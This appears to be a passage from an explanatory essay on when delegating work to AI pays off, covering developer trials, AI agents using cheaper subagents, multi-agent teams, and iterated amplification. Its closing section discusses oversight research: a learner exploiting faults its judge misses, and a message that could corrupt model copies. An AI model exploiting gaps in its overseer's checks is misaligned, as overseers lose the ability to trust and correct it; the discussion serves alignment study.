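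The size of the developer's lead over the AI seems to have mattered too. AI slowed developers down more on kinds of task they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a project's workflow) thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues call the comparisons between types of task only moderate evidence because they rest on small samples.

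Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them down about as much as it did the others. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, though the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI.

### Try, check and redo

In *Management as AI superpower* (January 2026), Ethan Mollick set out a rule for deciding when to hand work to AI. The user tries the AI, checks the result, and does the work alone if the result isn't good enough. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the task would take the user, how likely the AI's attempt is to succeed, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate an attempt. These correspond to *t*, *p* and *e + r* in the delegation condition, except that *e + r* doesn't include the waiting.

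Suppose a programmer could do a task in 120 minutes. Describing it to an AI takes her 10 minutes and checking the result takes 20, so each attempt takes 30 minutes of her time. The AI's price is negligible, and she does other work while it runs. If half of all attempts succeed, trying the AI once and doing the task herself if it fails takes her 30 minutes plus half of 120, or 90 minutes on average. The table shows her average time for other success rates and for more attempts.

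| What she does | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 120 min | 120 min | 120 min |
| Tries once, then does it herself | 126 min | 90 min | 54 min |
| Tries up to three times, then does it herself | 135 min | 68 min | 38 min |
| Keeps trying until it works | 150 min | 60 min | 38 min |

Extra attempts help her when *p* is 50 or 80 per cent and hurt her when it is 20 per cent. If she allows at most *n* attempts, the average number she makes is

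*A* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p*,

and the time she saves, compared with doing the task herself, is

*A* × (*p* × *t* − *e* − *r*).

The bracketed term is the average gain from a single attempt. Ignoring pay, it is positive exactly when the delegation condition holds. In this example, she gains if *p* is above 25 per cent.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a failure may be a sign that the task is too hard for the AI, which would make the next attempt less likely to succeed. In their *GDPval* study of professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues expect the chance to rise instead, because the user can correct the prompt after seeing what went wrong. They also expect the user to get quicker at checking. Either way, the programmer should stop once she thinks the next attempt has less than a 25 per cent chance of success.

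Given *GDPval*'s average times for doing and reviewing a task, the experts would save time by reviewing a model's work only if its success rate were above about 27 per cent. GPT-4o was well below this, and o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, was just above it, at 29.1 per cent. Mollick reports a rate of 72 per cent for GPT-5.2. At that rate, an expert would spend 109 minutes on review to save an average of 291, a net gain of about three hours, which matches Mollick's estimate.

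These results depend on what counts as success. Mollick's 72 per cent includes ties with the human professional, while Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation counts only wins, which puts GPT-5 at 39 per cent. When they asked other experts to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often rated it acceptable but not as good. Only about 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", so for someone who just needs usable work, GPT-5's *p* would have been above 80 per cent. But the experts rated about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, meaning errors such as a wrong diagnosis, and the time estimates don't include the harm from missing such an error.

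An ordinary supervisor may also need less time to review the work than the reviewers did. The reviewers had to get to know a task that somebody else had written, whereas a supervisor has usually written the brief and already knows the task.

Longer tasks offer more time to save, but models succeed at them less often. In *GDPval*, models' success rate was highest on tasks that took people less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

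### A second trial, and why it probably understates the gain

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. METR (2026), published in February, covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include zero.

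METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

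Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save her 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three, or 27.5 per cent overall. If she withholds those three from the trial because she would hate to do them without AI, the trial will record a saving of only 5 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people. Measuring time had become harder too, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

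### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys avoid the problem of asking people to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

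One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might have it build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. The delegation condition has the same weakness. It counts *t* as saved whenever the work is good, which is correct only if the supervisor would otherwise have done the task. If not, the benefit is the value of the result, which may be much less.

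Even the lower figures may be too high. The developers in the first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

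METR also tried to measure the effect on a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

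Wittig and Mailach (*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity in research on AI coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

### The assistant catches up

METR's *time horizon* is a useful measure of how quickly *p* has risen. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. In March 2025, during the first trial, the longest horizon was about an hour, and the developers' tasks averaged two hours. Even the best models would have failed most tasks of that length.

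*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump in time horizon from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test the newer model. By November 2026 METR had harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

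At the horizon, *p* is one half, so delegating is worthwhile if explaining and checking take less than half the time the task would take a person. For a 27-hour task, that allows more than 13 hours of supervision. However, the benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, and a model may do worse on a project that depends on unwritten knowledge, where explaining and checking also take longer.

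Kinniment and colleagues also found that the best models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so the capability gap has closed or reversed on many such tasks. A programmer may still know better than her assistant what she wants and how her project works, but she can no longer assume that she would write better code.

Explaining and checking still limit the speed-up, as they did for the lawyer. Even if every attempt succeeded, the programmer in the earlier example could be at most four times as fast.

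### Checking less

One software company seems to have saved time on checking. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review before it goes into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

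Output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using it and how much, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The pull requests also got longer, which suggests that people weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target.

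Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish statistically from zero. This fits the first trial, where developers of old and complicated projects struggled to give the AI the context it needed. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

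Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

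Developers didn't reverse or later fix changes any more often than before. This is reassuring but weak evidence about quality, because both measures count only problems that somebody noticed. In the delegation condition, the company had reduced *r*, and it is hard to know how many more errors got through.

Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That equals about 12 minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI, and AI tools were also doing much of the reviewing.

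## Strong AI models that delegate to weaker ones

The AI tools that programmers supervise often delegate work themselves. For a large job, a coding assistant can start a *subagent*, another model instance that takes on part of the work. The lead model writes a *brief*, and the subagent carries it out with its own tools and returns a short report. Subagents often run on the same model as the lead, but they can also run on a much weaker and cheaper one.

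These systems provide the most direct evidence on whether supervising a less capable agent is worthwhile, because researchers can run the same task with and without helpers, and everything the lead model reads or writes has a price.

### Why long tasks are expensive

An AI agent works in steps. At each step the model reads its *context*, which contains the task, everything the model has written so far and the output of every tool it has used. It then writes its next action, such as a search or a command, and the result is added to the context. Running an agent for a hundred steps therefore means paying for a hundred prompts, each longer than the last, as Gu and Lin (2026) point out in *Delegent*.

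Providers charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word, and give a large discount on text the model has just processed. GPT-6.1-Sol, the OpenAI model that leads most of Gu and Lin's experiments, costs $2 per million new tokens it reads, 10 cents per million repeated ones, and $10 per million it writes.

Suppose each step of a 100-step job adds 1,000 tokens to the context. By the last step, the model is reading 100,000 tokens at once. Over the whole job it reads about 5 million tokens, only 100,000 of them new, and this costs about 70 cents. The reading for a 25-step job would cost about 8 cents, so a job four times as long costs nearly nine times as much to read.

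A subagent starts with a fresh context and returns only its report to the lead. The lead doesn't have to do the subagent's steps itself, and the files and test logs that the subagent read stay out of the lead's context.

### A small model that does the legwork

Delegent, which is built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, pairs an expensive model with a cheap one. The expensive model plans the work, decides what to delegate and writes the final code. In a short instruction, Gu and Lin told it to delegate finding the relevant code and running the tests, but to make the code changes itself. They also told it to ask for reports of at most 150 words and to check any fact that a fix would depend on.

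The two helpers were Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needs a workstation, and MiniCPM5-2B, which has about 2 billion and fits on a laptop. Neither could do the lead's job. On 30 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software jobs, the 27B model solved 5 alone and the 2B model solved none. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50.

| Tasks | No weaker helper | With the 27B helper | With the 2B helper |
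|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 solved, $0.24 each | 46 solved, $0.11 each | 47 solved, $0.13 each |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 solved, $0.62 each | 63 solved, $0.23 each | 62 solved, $0.27 each |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 solved, $2.11 each | 29 solved, $0.70 each | 30 solved, $0.71 each |

These costs cover only the lead. Gu and Lin left out the cost of running the helpers because both can run on hardware a user already owns. Renting the 27B model instead adds about 10 cents per DeepSWE task, which brings the total to 38 per cent of the original cost. On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are shorter, the total is 57 per cent.

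On a typical DeepSWE task, the 27B helper made about 24 code searches, read 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. The 2B helper worked in much the same way but made 106 model calls per task, compared with 82 for the 27B helper.

The wide gap in ability mattered little, partly because the lead read every report and wrote the code itself, so it had a chance to catch a mistaken report before the mistake did any harm. GPT-6.1-Sol also has no great speed advantage at this kind of work, since it has to open a file to find out what is in it, just as the small model does. At published prices, each new token it reads costs about fifty times as much. Like the lawyer who employs a typist, it kept the work where it has the advantage, which was deciding what to change and writing the change.

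Delegation also worked for research questions. The lead answered 663 of 694 questions correctly both with and without the 27B helper, but using the helper reduced the cost to 41 per cent of what it was without it. The cost fell furthest, to between 25 and 31 per cent, when the search tool returned whole documents to read, and only to 63 per cent when the lead could pull out just the lines that matched its query. Checking took little effort in both cases because the software looked up each passage a helper quoted and showed the lead whether it was in the document.

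The fifty DeepSWE tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality from delegating. But across all 175 coding tasks, the lead solved 138 without a weaker helper, 138 with the 27B model and 139 with the 2B model, so a large loss is unlikely.

### What a brief and a report cost

GPT-6.1-Sol's briefs averaged 45 words. In one, it told the helper to find out how a programming language loads its modules, edit nothing, and report file paths and line numbers. A 45-word brief is about 60 tokens and costs 0.06 cents to write, and a 150-word report costs even less to read.

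The lead model's extra steps cost more than the words it writes in them, because it re-reads its whole context to write the brief and again for every check. Stating the delegation condition in cents instead of minutes shows how much this matters.

In an illustrative case, the lead has 50,000 tokens in its context and needs an investigation that would take it 20 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens of tool output and 100 tokens that the model writes. The lead will take 30 more steps after the investigation. If it delegates, it checks two facts itself. The helper's price per step comes from Gu and Lin's figures for the rented 27B model.

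| | Cents |
|---|---|
| **The lead investigates** | |
| Taking the 20 steps | 18.1 |
| Re-reading the findings in the next 30 steps | 6.6 |
| Total, *t* | 24.7 |
| **The lead delegates** | |
| Writing the brief, *e* | 0.6 |
| Reading the report and making two checks, *r* | 2.4 |
| The helper's computing, *c* | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.5 |

Delegating is worthwhile if the weaker model's report is usable more than about 22 per cent of the time. Tripling the length of the brief would hardly change this threshold.

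Now suppose the lead has only 5,000 tokens in its context, the investigation would take three steps, and five more steps remain. Investigating would cost the lead 1.2 cents, while delegating with the same two checks would cost 1.3. Delegating even to a perfect helper would lose money, mainly because checking two facts costs more than half as much as doing the whole investigation.

Handing over entire tasks would be much less attractive. Working alone, the 27B helper solved a sixth of its DeepSWE tasks. At that rate, letting it try first would save an average of about 35 cents of the lead's $2.11, before the cost of running the helper and checking its work. The checks would also be unreliable, since the lead itself fails about four in ten of these tasks. With the 2B helper, *p* was zero in the trial, so handing tasks to it would save nothing even if it were free.

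### Where the saving shrinks

Gu and Lin grouped the coding tasks by how many calls the lead made without a weaker helper. On tasks with fewer than 25 calls, delegation reduced the lead's cost only to about 60 per cent of what it was without the helper, and it raised the cost on 11 per cent of them. On tasks with more than 200 calls, delegation reduced the cost to about a quarter and did not raise it on any task.

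The result also depended on what the lead model chose to delegate. Claude Code lets a model delegate, and GPT-6.1-Sol started copies of itself on 98 per cent of DeepSWE tasks without any special instruction. These copies accounted for 53 per cent of its cost. The table shows the results of Gu and Lin changing the helper and the instruction separately.

| Helper on the 50 DeepSWE tasks | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
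|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 solved, 100% of cost | 34 solved, 60% of cost |
| 27B model | 28 solved, 55% of cost | 29 solved, 33% of cost |
| 2B model | 22 solved, 51% of cost | 30 solved, 34% of cost |

The lead solved seven fewer tasks when it used the 2B helper without the instruction. The number did not fall when the lead was given the instruction, because it then kept the main coding work for itself. A supervisor can therefore use a very weak subordinate safely only if it knows which work to keep.

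The copies are an example of replacement, and they make the case for weak helpers less clear. With the instruction, copies solved five more tasks than the 27B helper did and cost about $28 more in total. If that difference in solved tasks is real, copies are the better choice for anyone who values a solved task at more than about $5.60. But a difference of five tasks in fifty could be due to chance, and Gu and Lin don't claim that delegation improves performance.

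Using weak helpers cut the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on DeepSWE by 31 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-6.1-Sol. Opus usually plans before it acts. It took 18 steps of its own per task, while GPT-6.1-Sol took 84, so it had less work to delegate. It wrote longer briefs, at about 130 words, and used the helpers mainly to learn about the code before changing it. It solved 34 of the 50 tasks without helpers and 38 with them.

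Two models are not enough to show that the saving from delegation will shrink as models improve. Opus may differ from GPT-6.1-Sol in working style more than in ability. Gu and Lin also ran both models in Claude Code, which may suit Opus better because Anthropic makes it too.

Delegation also took longer. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with the 27B helper instead of 25, and short tasks took about twice as long. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour is waiting for the result, the extra 13 minutes cost about $22, while the saving on the lead model is $1.41. Weak helpers are therefore much more useful for jobs that run in the background.

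### Good scouts and bad programmers

Gu and Lin's lead agent did the coding itself. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) tested which work suits a weak helper by having lead agents delegate different stages of the same job. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents can run a finished program but can't see its code. The agents have to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests determine the score.

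The lead was GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Its helpers were either copies of itself or GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much per input token. The lead had instructions to use helpers for planning (which included working out what the original program did), writing the code, checking the result, or all three. Working alone with the same three-stage instructions, Sol scored 57.7 out of 100 and Luna scored 37.4. The table shows results for teams in which the lead could keep working while its helpers were busy.

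| Team | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Sol with Sol helpers for all three stages | 63.2 | $2.55 |
| Sol with Sol helpers for planning | 63.6 | $1.24 |
| Sol with Luna helpers for planning | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Sol with Luna helpers for writing code | 56.3 | $0.45 |
| Sol with Luna helpers for checking | 58.1 | $0.48 |

Teams made up only of strong agents generally cost three to seven times as much as one agent. Using helpers only for planning worked as well as using them for everything, at about half the cost. Luna planners raised the score by 2.8 points and Sol planners by 5.9, so Luna gave 47.5 per cent of the gain for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost.

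Planning suits weak helpers on this benchmark because it involves running the program many times with different inputs to discover what it does. Each planner ran it about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams gathered more information. A team with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of five agents and cost 70 per cent less, though Samway and colleagues ran these larger teams only once. Sol could manage sixteen planners because they sent back reports and Sol still wrote almost all of the code.

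Luna's code made the team worse than Sol alone. The lead can test or ignore a doubtful finding, but a module that a helper writes becomes part of the finished program. The helpers almost never edited the same files, so they weren't interfering with each other's work. As the number of programmers grew from two to sixteen, Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54 to 85 per cent. Each programmer ran the original program only about once, and the lead made the same five or six runs at the end whether it was combining two modules or sixteen. In terms of the delegation condition, the lead delegated more of the work that Luna did badly without increasing *r* to match. Kremer's careless workers likewise spoiled a product that others had made well.

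Letting helpers ask questions didn't solve the problem either. In Garicano's model of firms, a worker who is stuck asks an expert. When Samway and colleagues let helpers send messages during the work, the score of Sol teams with Luna helpers fell by 1.3 points. About half of the Luna helpers' messages failed, typically because the helpers addressed them wrongly. Sol replied to only 16 per cent of the Luna helpers' questions, compared with 74 per cent of those from its own copies.

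Helpers also did not make up for a weaker lead model. With Terra, a model between Sol and Luna in price and ability, as the lead and Luna models as planners, the score was about a tenth lower than Sol's alone.

Delegation saved money in Gu and Lin's experiments but cost extra here, even with cheap planners. One likely reason is that Sol alone made only about 22 tool calls per ProgramBench task, so it had little work to hand over. The planners mostly did investigations that Sol would otherwise have skipped, so delegation is worthwhile only if the results justify the extra cost, as when programmers use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Luna planners cost about 4 cents for each point they added to the score. Replacing them with Sol planners raised the score further, at a cost of 24 cents per additional point.

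Samway and colleagues also did not give the single agent the same budget as the teams, so Sol might have gained some of those points by using the extra 12 cents to work longer alone.

The best stage to delegate depends on the task. Samway and colleagues also tried Commit0, in which agents rebuild Python libraries from a skeleton that lists the files and functions. The skeleton left little to discover, and delegating the coding was the best choice in eight of ten settings. But this test had only 16 tasks, and the best models already had perfect scores on most of them.

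Earlier research is less favourable to mixed teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models on a web research benchmark. When one agent directed the others, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only strong models. Strong subagents also seemed to matter more than a strong lead, the opposite of what Samway and colleagues found. The models dated from 2025 and the task was different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a strong lead can't always make up for weak helpers.

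### Teams of equals

Most research on subagents concerns teams in which every agent uses the same model. These teams have no capability gap, but the lead still has to write briefs and check reports, so the studies show how much overhead delegating can add by itself.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the main study, all members of a team used the same model, and the team's total computing budget was the same as the single agent's. On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent scored 81 per cent higher than single agents, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team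 assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

From these results Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb, which says that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They fitted a statistical model in which the benefit of extra agents is proportional to

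0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. The idea behind the rule is that a good single agent leaves little to improve, while coordination costs as much as ever.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, doubts that there is a general threshold. Tasks with high success rates differ from other tasks in kind, and the models that do well on them differ too, so success rates alone may not explain why teams do worse. High scores also leave less room for differences to show. He found no sudden change at any success rate in the comparisons he had collected, and concluded that any threshold depends on the task. His check of this particular study was limited, since he used only 18 of its comparisons, each based on 20 tasks.

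The original figures give further reasons for caution. The 0.040 in the formula has an interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it can't be distinguished from zero. If the formula's other number is right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Some of the averages also contradict the rule. On a set of office tasks, single agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time, yet teams whose members debated did about 6 per cent better. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34 per cent of the time, yet teams with a lead did 19 per cent worse. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems a better guide than the success rate.

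Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also objects more broadly that many studies compare a team with a single attempt by one agent, so the team may win simply because it gets more tries. In the nine studies he reviewed, the team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons that also tested one agent combining several attempts, usually by majority vote. The team had no advantage over that agent in 53 of the 123. The studies cover many designs, including debates, so they are only indirect evidence about a lead agent with weaker helpers. But any supervisor that can easily repeat its own work has this option, so a helper has to improve the result more than another attempt would with the same resources.

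*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models delegate at the right time. Eight models did each of 166 office tasks, such as managing an online course or preparing a presentation from research papers, once alone and once with the option of starting subagents. The subagents had specialised instructions and tools but appear to have run on the same model as the lead, so they were equal to it in general ability.

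Having the option to delegate helped in 625 cases and did harm in 703. These totals make delegation look better than it was, because they include 305 helpful cases and 254 harmful ones in which the lead never used a subagent. Without those, delegation helped in 320 cases and did harm in 449.

When delegation did help, it was usually because subagents kept large amounts of material out of the lead's context or worked on separate parts of a task at the same time. In 124 of the harmful cases, the lead succeeded but spent extra on help it didn't need. In more than half of the cases where the lead failed at a task it had solved alone, the cause was a subagent's mistake that ended up in the final result.

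Better judgement about when to delegate would not have made delegation cheap. In one test, Ding and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model expert-written plans for what to delegate and when. On the tasks it delegated, the model succeeded about as often as it did alone. On the delegated tasks it completed, it needed about 13 per cent fewer steps in sequence than when working alone, but cost more than three times as much. The experts designed the plans to allow parallel work and keep the lead's context short, not to minimise cost. Such plans could suit someone in a hurry but would be a poor way to save money.

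### Delegating by habit

A supervisor that weighed the benefits of delegating against its drawbacks would delegate less when it didn't need help. Some models delegate about as often either way. In Ding and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used subagents on 93.5 per cent of the tasks that annotators thought a single agent could do efficiently, and on 92.2 per cent of the tasks that called for help. With subagents available, it cost about $4.20 more per task and succeeded less often.

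The instructions may have encouraged this, since they described the available subagents and gave examples of delegation. But the other models had the same kind of instructions and behaved very differently. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, delegated on only 16.8 per cent of the tasks that didn't need it. It was also the only model whose cost fell, by about 40 cents per task, while its success rate rose, by 10 percentage points. However, its caution also meant that it didn't delegate on about half of the tasks on which help was supposed to be worthwhile.

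Models differ as much in how often they delegate when they write software. Samway and colleagues found that, with minimal instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol started between four and five helpers per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 started fewer than one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, started three or four copies of itself, which roughly doubled its cost, and scored no higher than it did alone. Raising the limit from five helpers to twenty increased costs by 5 to 17 per cent in most settings without improving the results.

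A model's choice to delegate is therefore weak evidence that delegation is worthwhile. But the habit may be easy to correct. When Gu and Lin gave GPT-6.1-Sol their instruction but left it with copies of itself as helpers, its cost fell by 40 per cent and it solved no fewer tasks. Before the instruction, it had used about 23 calls per task to keep a to-do list and exchange messages with its subagents.

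## Training schemes with an overseer stronger than the learner

In AI training, an *overseer* judges or demonstrates work so that a *learner* gets better at it. The work itself may have no other use, whereas when one AI model delegates work to another, somebody usually needs the result. Some alignment researchers want the overseer to be more capable than the learner.

Some training schemes use an overseer stronger than the learner because a learner picks up whatever its judge rewards, including faults the judge misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes but also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. A judge who tests only whether it solves cubes will give it full marks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, replied that a smarter overseer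 with some insight into the learner's thinking could notice such side effects. A stronger overseer is hard to find once the learner is better than people at a task, so Christiano's proposal, *iterated amplification*, builds one out of the learner.

### One round of iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training scheme that starts with a person and several copies of the current model. Suppose the person has to compare two designs for a transit system. She asks one copy to compare the costs, another to judge how useful each design would be and a third to look for risks, then combines their answers. This takes longer than asking a single copy, but should give a better answer. The model then trains on many such answers until it can produce similar ones on its own. Copies of the improved model help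 the person in the next round.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. As the model improves, she spends more of her time coordinating copies of it, and the team stays "modestly smarter" than one copy. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and produces the training data in her place.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one of them, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must find where an item ends up after many steps. For 32 steps, the overseer asks where the item is after 16, then asks where an item starting from there would be after another 16. Splitting the question all the way down would take 32 look-ups. Training between rounds reduces this work, because once the model has learned to answer 16-step questions, the overseer needs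 only two calls to it.

The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, and every task had a known way of splitting it, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split real problems.

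### What it costs to split a question

Here, the effort of explanation goes into dividing a question into parts that a weaker copy can answer without seeing the whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person might ask one helper about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how the two might interact. The third question is harder to hand off because its helper needs to know what the other two found.

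*An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) offers a way to measure this difficulty. It represents a task as a network, linking any two unknowns that constrain each other, and looks for the division into overlapping groups that keeps the largest group as small as possible. The smaller that group is, the better the task splits. If every unknown constrains every other, one helper has to consider them all.

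A good brief can also be quite different from the original question. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a model to divide long documents among copies of itself. One training question asked how many sections of a document had more sentences with a proper noun than without. A copy that sees only half a section can't answer that, so the lead model has to ask each copy for both counts in each section, then total each count by section before comparing the two. It also has to word the request so that copies can pass it on to further copies.

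Safety may require even shorter briefs. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* contrasts an overseer who has between 15 minutes and a day to study a request with one who can see only about two to seven words at a time, from a vocabulary of 10,000. The limit is this tight because a longer message might contain an argument that corrupts one copy and then spreads to the rest. But a copy that sees only fragments of a sentence will translate it badly, so the limit raises *e* and lowers *p*.

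### Can many weak agents add up to a strong one?

Yudkowsky doubts that agents running for one day each could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. The agents he imagines start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, but none runs long enough to learn calculus, and he doesn't think a simple metaphor could replace it. In terms of the delegation condition, explaining the task to a subordinate would take longer than the subordinate runs.

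The agents could still follow rules for running a program much smarter than they are. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following instructions. But then the program would have the understanding, and the agents' good intentions wouldn't influence what it did.

Christiano agreed that good agents don't automatically make a good system, and that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought people who each had only a short time would still eventually reach good enough answers. He said the dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by experiment.

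In the comments on the exchange, one participant doubted that short-lived workers could find out how to upload a human brain to a computer. The participant accepted that 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could probably match one scientist who thought for a year, but not if each had only ten minutes. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add something. Ten minutes is too short for that, however many scientists there are. One reply was that a group can divide up the knowledge as well as the work, so nobody has to learn all of it.

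### What experiments have found

Around the time of this exchange, a research group called Ought was preparing to test task-splitting with people. The newest evidence comes from language models. An early success was a 2021 OpenAI system that summarised whole books. It could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it summarised sections and then summarised the summaries. Sandlund describes its summaries as competitive with human ones.

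In Sandlund's own experiment, each copy of a small open model could read 8,000 tokens. Each copy had one tool for reading part of the document and another for starting a fresh copy with written instructions. The table shows scores on OOLONG-synth, a benchmark of counting and comparison questions about long documents.

| Document length (tokens) | Small model, trained to split the work | Same model before training, reading everything | GPT-5.4, reading everything |
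|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 54% | 72% |
| 40,000 | 54% | 39% | 60% |
| 80,000 | 56% | – | 54% |
| 160,000 | 46% | – | 56% |
| 320,000 | 47% | – | 48% |

Weak copies with small contexts roughly matched a much stronger model at two of the three longest input lengths. There were only 30 questions at each length, so gaps of a few points mean little. Splitting the input among copies also lost information on some tasks. In a second benchmark, the score for finding a document's most common words fell from 100 to 18 per cent as the document grew, because the copies discarded too much information when they combined their counts.

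The weak model had to be taught how to split documents. Before training, it sometimes tried to read the whole document itself and sometimes passed the entire question to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, split documents more sensibly but started so many copies that 100 questions cost $300 in computing, and it still overcounted. Sandlund used even stronger models to produce the training examples. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) also found that models depend on being shown how to split. Its system beat the alternatives in 11 of 12 settings, using 12.9 times as many tokens, but removing the worked examples cut its scores by 70 per cent on average.

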